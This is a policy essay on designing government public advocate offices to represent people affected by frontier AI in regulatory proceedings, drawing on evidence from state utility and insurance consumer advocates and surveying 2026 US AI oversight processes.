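# Designing public advocates to represent people affected by frontier AI in regulatory proceedings

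## What a public advocate is and why governments create one

A public advocate is a government office that argues for a defined group of people before another public body and has no power to decide anything itself. Most American examples work in utility regulation. When an electric company asks a state commission for permission to raise prices, it sends lawyers, accountants and expert witnesses. The state's advocate brings its own to argue the other side for households, most of which never learn about the case.

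A public advocate is a government agency created to influence the decisions of another agency (Stein 2012, *Perilous Proxies*). Stein and much of the legal literature call it a "proxy advocate". The political scientist William Gormley, whom Stein cites, described the arrangement as setting "a bureaucrat to catch a bureaucrat". If legislators suspect that a regulator lacks information, or has become too sympathetic to the companies it oversees, they can appoint an advocate to supply the missing information and monitor how the regulator uses it.

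A public advocate's office is unusual in having a single mandate, a legal duty to represent one set of interests without balancing them against others. The law names a constituency, such as residential electricity customers, and the advocate argues for those people, while the company argues for its own profits.

The advocate also has the right to file evidence in the regulator's official record. This matters because the agency has to base its decision on that evidence. It can easily set aside an angry letter about high bills. But if the advocate's economist files testimony that the company has overstated its costs by a tenth, the agency has to explain why if it still sides with the company. If it gives no good reason, the advocate can win on appeal. Stein calls this an idealized picture. It works best where a regulator decides on a formal record and a court can check the reasoning.

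Finally, the advocate only recommends. It can file the better evidence and lose.

A legislature could also tell an office to argue for people affected by frontier AI, since nothing in this design is specific to electricity. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that develop them. The office would appear in regulatory proceedings, the formal processes in which a public body makes a rule, sets a price, grants a permission or decides a case.

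### Offices that are easy to mistake for an advocate

Legislators have asked more than once why they should pay for a public advocate when governments already employ regulators and others to protect the public. One reason is that regulators may have to consider other interests too. A utility commission, for example, has to consider investors as well as households. William Barvick wrote in 1978 that Missouri's Public Service Commission, strictly speaking, "does not protect the public interest; it determines the public interest." At a 1979 hearing, Representative Edward Madigan asked Howard Heffron, who ran a short-lived federal advocate for rail users, whether the railway regulator wasn't there to protect the public already. Heffron replied, in an answer Stein reprints, that somebody had to give the regulator other evidence, because it would otherwise hear only from well-financed interests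 that follow its proceedings closely with specialist help.

An ombudsman deals with individual grievances. Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsmen, for example, investigate complaints that a public authority has treated someone badly, and they can criticize the authority but not overturn what it did. A public advocate exists to push for a different policy, which an ombudsman is not supposed to do, and the advocate can contest a decision in the proceeding itself. The two roles can overlap in practice. Texas lets its utility advocate take on some individual customers' complaints, although Colorado's statute keeps its advocate out of them.

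Inspectors general look for fraud and misconduct inside government. The US Commerce Department has one, and the department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. The inspector general would investigate if a CAISI official took a bribe from a developer, but would have no misconduct to investigate if officials honestly proposed a weak testing standard. In that case, a public advocate would argue for a stronger standard.

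A prosecutor, such as a US attorney who charges a company with fraud, enforces law that already exists. An advocate tries to change what the rule will be. (Some states muddy this by giving both jobs to the attorney general.)

Private campaign groups come closest to being public advocates. In the 1970s, the Aviation Consumer Action Project argued for airline passengers before the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then regulated airlines. Its work there closely resembled a public advocate's, but no statute specified whom it had to represent, and it could appear only as often as its budget allowed.

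An office's title does not show whether it is a public advocate in this sense. The member directory of the National Association of State Utility Consumer Advocates (NASUCA) lists offices with names such as Consumer Counsel, People's Counsel and Utility Consumer Advocate. Delaware does use the title Public Advocate, and its office is of the kind described here. Delaware Public Advocate's *Public Advocate Named Vice President* (2022) reports that the state's advocate, Andrew Slater, was taking up a post in NASUCA.

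New York City's Public Advocate is a different kind of office, held by an elected city politician. On October 5, 2026, Jumaane Williams questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google at a City Council hearing and asked which single guardrail they would oppose most strongly (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). Because this was a legislative hearing, no regulator had to respond to his evidence and there was no ruling to appeal. His office also publishes reports and takes residents' problems through a hotline and a walk-in desk, which makes it closer to an elected ombudsman.

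### Why users do not defend a rule that benefits them

A hypothetical rule would save 100 million users of AI products $3 each and cost five developers $40 million each. The users would gain $300 million and the developers would lose $200 million. The rule may well fail even though society would come out $100 million ahead.

A single user has $3 at stake, which is less than the value of the hour she would spend reading the proposal and writing to the agency to defend the rule. Her letter probably wouldn't change the outcome, and if the rule passes she gets her $3 whether she helped or not. Every other user can reason the same way. But if a developer spends $5 million on lawyers, studies and lobbyists, and this raises the chance of defeating the rule by 25 percentage points, its expected saving is a quarter of the $40 million it has at stake, or $10 million, which is twice what it spent. Developers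 can also be tempted to let one another pay, but five companies can agree to share the expense through a trade association, which a hundred million strangers can't do.

This is the collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A public advocate gets around it because the contributions that fund the office are compulsory. If a tax or levy on those same users raised $3 million a year for an office, each would pay 3 cents a year, and nobody could benefit without paying.

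The advocate's position will not always be the best one for society. If the rule cost each developer $80 million, society would lose $100 million overall, but an advocate whose only mandate was to represent users would still have every reason to defend it. The regulator therefore still has to weigh total benefits against total costs.

Olson's account is also too pessimistic. People join causes for moral and ideological reasons, as Stein acknowledges, and consumer groups do exist. But these groups then have to cover the cost of taking part in proceedings. Stein cites figures of $30,000 to $40,000 in 1972 dollars to participate in a Food and Drug Administration proceeding, and around $100,000 to contest a utility's rate increase. In 1976 the eleven large airlines spent $2,851,000 on outside lawyers for proceedings before the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Aviation Consumer Action Project, the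 only active consumer group, spent half of its $40,000 budget there, so the airlines outspent it by about 140 to one. Online filing has since made the paperwork cheap, but expert analysis is still expensive.

Up to a point, each additional dollar spent on a proceeding can achieve more than the last, so a small budget may be a greater handicap than its size suggests. A group that can pay only the filing costs gets its opinion into the record, while one that can also pay an expert can test the company's numbers. If that group returns year after year, the agency starts to take it seriously. This favors a permanent office with staff over occasional interventions, even for the same total spending.

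### Regulatory capture

No one in the example above has to behave badly. The developers argue their case, the users don't take part, and the regulator decides based on what it has heard. Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence, of this or any other kind, shifts a policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces the theory of regulatory capture to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Dickinson thinks AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology moves fast, a few companies hold most of the money, and those companies know far more about their own systems than any agency does. Officials who recognize this gap ask company experts for advice, and the experts recommend standards that resemble what their companies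 already do, which smaller rivals then struggle to meet.

Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy real-estate developer had threatened to put a strict privacy law to the voters, and legislators hurried through their own version to preempt his, relying partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. The resulting act had vague definitions and imposed compliance costs that large firms could absorb more easily than small ones. Dickinson accepts that the act expanded users' rights and that this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith.

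Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to existing general law, since the real choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be." That follows only if industry remains the only source of expertise, and a public advocate is an attempt to add another. It is uncertain how far an advocate could succeed, because by Dickinson's own account companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, such as how users behave and how firms adjust their systems after release. An advocate would start out knowing as little of this as the regulator does.

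### Who takes part in AI policymaking

The theory predicts that companies will present evidence and the public will not. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this prediction for AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, and the result was somewhat unexpected.

The researchers collected 40 federal dockets on AI from 10 agencies, keeping only those that led to some government response. A docket here is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. Of the 13,698 comments in these dockets, the researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, then removed mass-campaign duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

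Businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group, but cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. Government bodies, universities, civil society organizations and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Individuals cited 38% fewer than businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Companies did not stand out for citing their own work, since 55% of all self-citations came from 38 commenters of several types, including universities and civil society groups. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a route to capture.

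That finding weakens the simplest argument for an advocate, which is that companies flood the agency with research and nobody responds, because civil society groups do respond. But the finding has limits. The study counts trade associations separately from businesses, though they mostly speak for industry. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of the firms, so industry as a whole supplies more evidence than the business category suggests. A count of citations also misses evidence that a company can draw from its own experience or from internal data without a reference. Finally, the study could not measure how this evidence affected regulators, partly because many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule.

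Older research on who influences regulation, mostly from outside AI, is split. Marissa Golden's 1998 study of ten federal rules found no undue business influence, but Jason and Susan Yackee's 2006 study of thirty rules found that business comments carried disproportionate weight.

Members of the public write to agencies about AI in large numbers, but they rarely supply the kind of material regulators use. Before their analysis, Tran and colleagues removed 8,327 comments from individuals for being too short, about 60% of all the comments the agencies received. The study also cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A public advocate's job is largely to turn widely shared complaints into that kind of material.

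Companies also have several less visible channels than comments, chiefly lobbying. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 566 clients lobbying on AI-related issues in federal disclosures for 2023. These clients had 3,410 lobbyist-client relationships involving 2,136 lobbyists, and 85% of those relationships were on behalf of corporations or corporate-aligned trade groups. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives a lower count for the same year from the watchdog OpenSecrets, 460 organizations, but that was still more than 190% higher than in 2022.

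Those figures are now out of date. In *Generative Influence*, written for the same campaign group, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people lobbying on AI issues in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. Their method, which also covers data centers, gives 2,210 for 2023. The corporate share was 82%.

Public Citizen wants more AI regulation, but it worked from public filings, and the imbalance is too large to be explained by its views. The totals do make the corporate side look more united than it is. They include every lobbyist who worked on AI even once in the year. Frontier developers are a small part of the corporate side, which also includes retailers, drug companies and film studios, some of which buy AI or fear it.

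### How advocates spread through the states

The first American utility regulator was a Massachusetts railroad board established in 1869. Wisconsin began setting utility rates by administrative process in 1907, and nearly every state had followed by 1921. Stein notes that private utilities had promoted the idea to calm populist anger and head off demands for city-owned power. The new commissions had to balance everyone's interests, but people who were bad at representing themselves still had to do so.

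The federal railway regulator hired outside lawyers to act for the public as early as 1903. These lawyers, who included the later Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, worked on contract and had no permanent office. In 1923 Missouri told its utility commission's general counsel to defend consumers. In 1924 Maryland created the first independent office, the People's Counsel, which had a duty to appear before the utility commission and a right to use the commission's experts and records. Stein finds the Maryland statute remarkably similar to those in force today.

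Then very little happened for half a century. The District of Columbia created an office in 1926, abolished it in 1952 and brought it back in 1975. Indiana acted in 1941 and Rhode Island in 1966. The energy crisis of the 1970s changed this by pushing up household bills at a time when trust in government was low and federal money was available for state advocates. Legislators noticed that households, unlike factories, can't pass price rises on to customers. When Ohio's legislature created its office, it cited residential consumers' historical lack of representation before utility regulators. By 1978 twenty states had independent advocates and another twelve had given the job to their attorneys general. Congress, meanwhile, debated a general consumer advocate for the whole federal government but never passed a bill to create one.

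Another explanation is political self-interest. Guy Holburn and Richard Vanden Bergh, whose work Stein cites, found that elected politicians were more likely to create state advocates when they were unsure of staying in office after the next election. They argue that center-left coalitions used the offices to lock in their gains. A politician who expects to lose power has good reason to leave behind an advocate who will keep appearing at hearings. This is compatible with the first explanation, since politicians worried about the next election would have had a reason to act quickly on an office that high bills had already made popular.

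By 2012, Stein counted advocates in 45 states, all but Idaho, Louisiana, Mississippi and the two Dakotas. The best current figure comes from NASUCA, which representatives of 16 state offices founded in Columbus, Ohio, in 1979. It reports 63 member advocates in 45 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Barbados and Jamaica, although the same page later gives the number as 62. These may not be the same 45 states, since Stein counted states with an advocate and NASUCA counts its own members. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel still belongs, and its *Associations and Boards* describes membership as a way to increase the office's influence on behalf of the state's residential consumers.

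## Deciding whether a public advocate is the right instrument

Forty-five states have a public advocate, which is good evidence that legislators like the idea but weak evidence that the offices change what regulators decide. Economists have tested for that effect mostly in electricity prices, because a commission's decision there is a number.

### Effects on electricity prices

When a commission sets electricity prices, it also sets the allowed return on equity, which is the percentage profit shareholders may earn on the money they have put into the company. No statute or court ruling dictates how to calculate it, so commissioners have discretion and an advocate can argue about what the percentage should be.

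*Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* (Holburn and Spiller, 2002) studied price reviews of electric utilities in the 1980s. Commissions in states with advocates allowed lower returns, and utilities in those states delayed requesting reviews. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) covered all 1,349 major reviews completed between 1980 and 2007, involving 186 utilities. It counted 33 states that had set up an advocate by statute.

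Utilities that expect an unfavorable review put it off, so the reviews on record are not a random sample. Those in states with an advocate may be the ones the companies felt most confident about. Fremeth and colleagues therefore jointly estimated the chance of a review in any given year and the return the commission allowed when one took place. They also compared each state with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as long-standing hostility to utilities.

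They estimate that an advocate lowered the allowed return by 0.45 percentage points on average. The average utility in 2007 had $1.75 billion of equity, so this came to $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. Spread evenly over all customers, it took $6.12 off a household's annual bill. A household would barely notice, but the average advocate's office cost only $1 million to $2 million a year at about that time, and most states have more than one utility. (The money comes out of shareholders' profits, so customers gain it without society as a whole becoming richer.)

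Utilities in states with advocates were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year. The researchers think that companies control their costs more tightly to avoid a fight, or put off the review. This can hurt customers when a company's costs are falling, because without a review the old, higher prices stay in place.

All of this assumes that the advocates caused the difference. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) found that states were more likely to create advocates after large rises in fuel costs, and that politics mattered even more than costs. A legislature angry about high bills could create an advocate and pressure the commission directly in the same year. Comparing the same state before and after it created an advocate doesn't separate the advocate's effect from the effect of that pressure.

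The timing makes this worse. Only the 17 states that created an advocate in 1980 or later allow a before-and-after comparison, and 13 of them did so by 1984, leaving at most four years of earlier data for each. Allowed returns then fell nationwide as interest rates came down. The model adjusts for interest rates but not for calendar year, so its estimate of the advocates' effect may include part of that national decline.

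Fremeth and colleagues tried to correct for the selection problem by looking for something that predicts which states have an advocate but has no other connection with electricity prices. They chose whether the state has an ombudsman, since ombudsmen don't take part in price reviews. With this adjustment, the estimated effect rose to 0.83 percentage points. But the adjustment is weak. They expect the two offices to go together because some states have stronger pro-consumer feeling, and that feeling could also make commissioners tougher on utilities, whether or not the state has an advocate.

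There may also be an error that makes the measured difference smaller than the true one. Stein counts a dozen more states with advocates than they do, so some of the states they treat as having no advocate probably had somebody arguing for households, such as a lawyer in the attorney general's office. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

It is much less clear which customers gain. Fremeth and colleagues found that advocates shifted costs from households to businesses, saving the average household $42 a year, far more than it gained from lower profits. This estimate rests on just three states that created advocates after 1990, and the researchers advise caution. Holburn and Spiller had found the opposite in the earlier data, with households paying more relative to industrial customers where there was an advocate. They suspected that well-organized industrial users had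 more influence over the advocates than households did. An office that represents "consumers" in general may therefore end up serving the best-organized ones.

### Settlements in Florida

In many price cases, the company and its opponents settle before a ruling and ask the commission to approve the deal. An advocate could have most of its influence in these negotiations.

Littlechild (2006), in *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida*, reviewed 233 decisions on telephone, gas and electricity revenues between 1976 and 2002. Florida's advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, had started work in 1974. In 93 of these cases, the question was whether a company was earning too much. The office settled 29 of them, which accounted for 77% of the total value of the price cuts. The average cut was $49.6 million with a settlement and $6.7 million without one.

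Companies asked for price increases in another 82 cases, and the office signed settlements in only six of them. The companies got 35% of what they asked for in those six cases, compared with 52% in the rest.

These gaps don't measure what the advocate achieved, because the office chose which cases to settle. Littlechild expected both sides to want to be associated with a large price cut, because the advocate would get credit and the company would look generous instead of defeated. If so, cases heading for large cuts would settle more often, even if settling didn't make the cuts larger. The commission could also order a large cut without a settlement. In 1988, after the advocate and Southern Bell failed to settle a case, the commission ordered reductions that Littlechild values at over $290 million.

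In a second paper, *The Bird in Hand*, Littlechild (2007) tried to work out what would have happened without the electricity settlements. He compared their terms with the commission's earlier decisions, its staff's analyses and, where he could, the parties' opening positions. He concluded that the settlements cut electricity revenues by more than $3 billion, and that about three quarters of that reduction might never have happened without them.

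He attributes this to the parties' ability to trade things that the commission did not usually offer. A litigated price lasted only until somebody brought another case, possibly the next year. The later settlements fixed prices for three or four years and let the company keep part of any extra revenue, so it had a reason to accept an initial cut. In 1999 Florida Power & Light agreed to a $350 million reduction on these terms, and customers' share of the extra revenue was worth another $217.8 million.

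This is more persuasive than the raw averages, but it is still one economist's reading of Florida's files, with no other state for comparison. Jack Shreve ran the office for more than 25 of those years. Florida may have had an unusually good negotiator, and a law creating a similar office can't guarantee another.

Settlements also have drawbacks that don't show up in price data. The parties meet in private, so the public can see the deal but not what each side gave up for it. *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation*, which also uses Florida data, estimates that the advocate and the company both gave more weight to the immediate price change than to later prices and revenues. An advocate in AI proceedings could make the same mistake by accepting a visible concession, such as a new warning label, in return for weaker testing rules in later years.

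The people the advocate represents may also disagree with the deal. In 2013 Florida's advocate, J.R. Kelly, signed a settlement with Duke Energy over the costs of one closed nuclear plant and another the company never built. WFSU (2013) reported that several consumer advocates asked the commission to delay its decision and hear from more customers.

A company can also settle without the advocate. Florida's Office of Public Counsel had the same legal duty in August 2025 as in Shreve's day, but Florida Power & Light settled with other parties. The Public Counsel, Walt Trierweiler, objected that they were "a minority coalition of very large customers" (Ritchie, 2025, *Watchdog says Florida utility settlement benefits special interests*). His office and some consumer groups filed a rival settlement, but the commission's chairman dismissed it, according to WUWF's *'Counter proposal' nixed in FPL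 rate case* (2025).

### Government advocates and private representatives in insurance

A legislature can strengthen the consumer side by creating a government office to serve as a public advocate, or by supporting private groups that would otherwise have little voice, for example by giving them seats on an advisory panel or repaying their costs. In *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the first approach "proxy advocacy" and the second "tripartite."

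In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Schwarcz compared such programs in insurance, which American states regulate. According to the book's editors, he saw considerable potential in several of them and concluded that the two most successful forms could work best together. This judgment covers one industry and has no effect size like the one for electricity.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write model laws together, has a program that strengthens private representatives. The NAIC selects people from consumer groups to take part in its proceedings and pays the expenses of those who need help. Representatives can decline the money to stay financially independent of the regulators (ThinkAdvisor, 2015).

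The program was tiny when Schwarcz took part in it. PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned by Insurers* (2009) quotes another representative, Birny Birnbaum, who put its annual budget at $120,000, less than a single industry lobbyist earned. Schwarcz added that the representatives had other jobs and that most could do little between meetings. In PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010), Birnbaum said insurers had over a thousand people working on the association's proceedings. Both men had an interest in a bigger budget, but they were well placed to know what the existing one could pay for.

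The representatives know particular problems closely. Those listed for 2024 include Bonnie Burns, a consultant to California Health Advocates whose subjects include long-term care insurance and supplements to Medicare, the federal health program for older people (NAIC 2024). A government office with a few lawyers and an economist would struggle to match that knowledge on every subject. But it could work full time and pay for an actuary, which volunteers can't. This is probably why combining the two looks attractive.

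### Alternatives for AI

Intervenor compensation is the simplest way to strengthen private groups. California's utility regulator, for example, repays groups that it finds made a substantial contribution to its decision. AI regulators would have groups to pay, since Tran and colleagues found that civil society organizations already cite more sources in AI dockets than businesses do. A regulator can also pay groups that disagree. If a disability organization wanted quick access to a new model and a child-safety group wanted more testing first, each could hire its own expert, whereas a single advocate would have to choose between them.

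Compensation programs usually pay groups after the decision, so a group needs enough money to carry the costs for months or years. Groups can also skip a dull proceeding about test documentation, whereas a legislature can require a public advocate to take part. The regulator judges how useful its critics' contributions were. The groups also may not speak for the people affected. *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), a Georgetown University paper, warns that many civil society groups in technology policy mainly pass on the views of credentialed experts, and that some depend on industry money. A compensation program would at least need to ask applicants who funds them.

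A citizens' utility board is a nonprofit that a legislature creates and consumers voluntarily join and fund. Illinois has had one since 1983. In a 2006 case, the electricity company Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11%. The board hired an expert who used a different valuation method to argue for a much lower figure, and the commission allowed 10.045%, less than its own staff had recommended. Fremeth and colleagues use this case to show how an advocate works, and they count the Illinois board among the 33 state advocates they study, so their results are partly evidence for boards too.

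Members can vote out a board's directors if they dislike its positions, which the public can't do with an appointed advocate. But a board has to recruit members, which brings back the collective action problem, while a publicly funded advocate doesn't need them. Some boards used to put appeals for members in utilities' billing envelopes, but in 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* that California could not force a utility to mail out a consumer group's message. A law requiring AI companies to display such appeals in their apps would probably meet the same objection.

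Cohen and colleagues want to involve people before an agency has drafted anything. They propose an Office for Public Participation in every agency, led by a career civil servant who reports to the agency's senior leadership. The office would organize meetings, explain technical material in plain language and make sure that comments reach the staff who need them. An advocate who argues for one side would be poorly suited to running such meetings. But the office's director works for the agency and can't sue it for ignoring what people said.

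Their second proposal is a standing public advisory committee for each agency. Communities would choose the members, and industry would have no seats, although the agency could pass on information from companies. The committee could recommend new subjects for regulation and point out gaps in enforcement, and the agency would have to give a formal, timely answer if it rejected a recommendation. This power matters particularly in AI, where the most important decision may be one that no agency has opened a proceeding on. But part-time members can't easily check a company's technical evidence, so the committee would do better if it could call on an advocate's staff. Cohen and colleagues mention independent public advocates as one way to document harms and flag gaps in enforcement, and they warn that too many layers of participation can bring an agency to a halt.

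An AI ombudsman could help people whom an advocate would miss. If a housing agency used an automated system to reject a family's application, the ombudsman could get the file, find the error and recommend a correction. An advocate working on a rule about testing standards wouldn't help that family. But the ombudsman has to stay impartial and so couldn't then argue for a better rule.

If one AI office both resolved complaints and represented people in regulatory proceedings, officials and companies would have a reason to withhold files, since the office could use anything they handed over to resolve a complaint as evidence against them in the next proceeding. Complaints are still good evidence, so a safer arrangement is for a separate ombudsman to publish anonymized statistics that the advocate can use like anyone else. American ombudsmen mostly deal with government bodies, so one who could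 investigate private developers would need new powers.

*The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a pilot program for people with direct experience of automated decisions, such as job applicants screened out by software and defendants whose bail depends partly on a risk score. It calls these people decision subjects. The program would be modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's Patient Representative Program, which has more than 200 members. Patients have sat on the FDA's advisory committees since 1993, advising on questions such as how much risk is acceptable in return for relief from symptoms. The agency trains them and covers their travel and lost pay.

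Lenhart wants similar representatives to advise the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which drafts technical standards. The representatives could help decide what error rate is tolerable, which metrics matter and what counts as an AI incident. An advocate's lawyers have no special insight into these questions. But representatives advise officials from inside and have no right to file opposing evidence or appeal. Patients who advise the FDA have complained that they can't tell whether they influence anything.

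The proposal also suits particular uses of AI better than frontier models. Lenhart thinks decision subjects would contribute most on systems such as hiring software, where people can judge the system in the setting where it is used, and that general standards on testing and documentation are less suitable. A rule on how a developer tests a general-purpose model before release is one of these general standards, so an advocate with technical staff would probably add more in that proceeding.

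### Measuring success without a price

In an electricity case, most households want lower bills without losing reliable service. The public's interest in an AI decision is often less clear. Suppose a regulator is deciding how much testing a developer must do before it releases a model that is very good at biology. More testing makes it less likely that somebody will use the model to build a weapon, but it also delays research that could help patients. The same people may be exposed to both the weapon risk and the delay, and they can reasonably disagree about how to weigh them.

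An advocate can improve the estimates of risk and delay. Its expert might show that the developer has understated how often the model's safeguards fail, or overstated how long the tests take. But better estimates can't establish how much delay people should accept for a given reduction in risk. Interviews, surveys or a representative panel can at least show how much they would accept. The evidence from utilities therefore applies best to factual disputes in which nobody is checking the industry's figures.

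An advocate's effect also depends on whether the regulator must explain its decisions. Fremeth and colleagues caution that advocates may have less effect in countries such as the United Kingdom, where regulators have weaker duties to give reasons and address the evidence. The same caution applies to an American AI process in which companies make voluntary commitments and the agency does not have to give anyone a reasoned reply.

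Even without a price, an evaluator could measure how far the final rule moved from the draft towards what the advocate asked for. If the draft gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, the advocate asks for three and the final rule allows seven, the rule has moved two thirds of the way. People who don't know which party asked for which change could do the scoring. The evaluator could also count the findings in the decision that depend on evidence only the advocate supplied.

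These measures show whether the advocate had influence. To find out whether it was also right, the evaluator could check the forecasts two years later. If the developer had predicted that a safeguard would fail once in a thousand attempts and the advocate had predicted once in twenty, data on the released model would show who was closer. The evaluator could also track how many wrong automated decisions people get reversed, how long eligible researchers wait for access to a model, and the rate of reported incidents, although better reporting can raise that rate. Finally, a random sample of the people represented could read a summary of the office's arguments and say whether the office had argued for what they wanted.

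An office whose budget depended on such scores would learn to ask for more than it wanted and to pick fights it expected to win. Littlechild couldn't rule out this kind of selection in Florida's settlements, where the advocate may have picked the cases in which the companies' arguments were weakest. One remedy is to list every proceeding the office could join in a year and use a lottery to decide which of the less important ones it joins, so that an evaluator can compare those it joined with those it didn't. The evaluator should also record what the office did in each case. Fremeth and colleagues recommend this for utilities, because their own data show only whether a state had an advocate.

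There are too few federal AI proceedings to measure an advocate's effect quickly. Tran and colleagues found 40 federal AI dockets that met their criteria, compared with 1,349 reviews available for electricity. Suppose an advocate joined 20 of 40 proceedings and raised the share decided in its favor from 30% to 60%. Ordinary statistical tests would miss this effect about half the time. A legislature that creates an AI advocate will therefore have to judge it for years mainly by reading its cases one by one.

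### Choosing between them

The table applies only if there is a proceeding to join and the regulator has to respond to evidence. If the regulator has no duty to respond, the legislature should create one first, or set up an advisory committee that can demand a reply.

| Condition | Favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The people affected broadly agree on what they want, and the dispute is about technical facts | Advocate | One office can hire experts and argue a single position |
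| Proceedings recur for years, and no private group can afford to attend them all | Advocate | Permanent staff build up knowledge and have a duty to appear |
| The people affected disagree about values, and capable groups exist on several sides | Funded private groups | Each group can make its own case |
| The legislature expects only one or two important proceedings | Funded private groups | A permanent office would have too little to do |
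| The decisions are technical, but officials also need to know how a system treats people in practice | Both | The advocate tests the company's evidence, and the groups supply experience |
| The parties often settle in private | Both | A private group can object to a deal that the advocate has signed |

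## Finding the AI decisions in which an advocate could appear

An advocate needs a proceeding to appear in. A utility case has a formal record and a commission that must respond to the evidence in it. It also has a deadline, so the advocate knows when to file.

A federal rulemaking usually offers much the same. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes its proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and explains its final rule. Courts have struck down rules because the agency didn't respond to a serious objection. In an adjudication, an advocate can do more, such as question the company's witnesses, but usually only if it has party status.

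Very little oversight of frontier AI in 2026 works in either of these ways. Most of it consists of private tests, companies' own policies, and negotiations between executives and officials.

### Oversight with no place to appear

CAISI tests frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. An advocate admitted to the testing would have no decision to argue over, because CAISI doesn't rule on whether the developer may release the model. The advocate could try to influence how CAISI tests. In January 2026, CAISI asked for public comments on securing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and an advocate could have filed evidence on which failures hurt ordinary users most. But CAISI's guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't have to respond to comments.

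Making the tests compulsory wouldn't necessarily fix this. In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI's proposal also included no public comment process for changing the requirements. Anthropic's rival framework would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, which would give an advocate a meaningful decision to argue over.

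The White House has its own voluntary review of frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2, but the review's framework is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish it, though they accept that some parts may have to stay secret. An advocate can't argue that a model falls short of the framework's standard when nobody outside the process has read it.

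Some of the year's most important decisions came out of negotiations. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the government lifted both restrictions after informal talks. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that both companies had called the government's demands excessive. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 and a bank that feared its hacking abilities would both have had a stake in the outcome, but there was no docket in which they, or anyone on their behalf, could comment.

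On September 29, six companies signed a one-page White House Accord. Each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so reports on that work go to the company's own directors. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and an advocate would have no right to attend.

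Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It is supposed to consult consumers and public interest groups, so an advocate could send it evidence now. But the task force doesn't have to explain what it leaves out, and its report won't bind anyone.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, may give an advocate a limited chance to be heard. It has started investigating several AI companies. Outsiders can't take part in an investigation, but when the commission settles a case through its own administrative process, it publishes the proposed order and takes comments for 30 days before making it final. If a company settles this way, an advocate who is prepared could use that time to argue that the order is too weak.

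### State laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties. No official approves the framework, so an advocate has no proceeding in which to oppose a bad one. The advocate could complain to the attorney general, who doesn't have to act.

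The law's annual review of its definitions gives an advocate a better opening. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update definitions such as "frontier model", which determine whom the law covers. The department must take account of input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. An advocate is a government body, so it could file evidence that a dangerous model falls outside the definition. The legislature would still decide whether to change it.

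New York's RAISE Act gives oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and any rules that office writes would go through the state's ordinary comment process. Illinois requires safety audits. California enacted laws in the autumn of 2026 creating a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Decisions about who qualifies as an auditor would be well suited to an advocate's participation, because a lenient auditor can make the other safeguards ineffective, but the state would have to let outsiders object to applicants.

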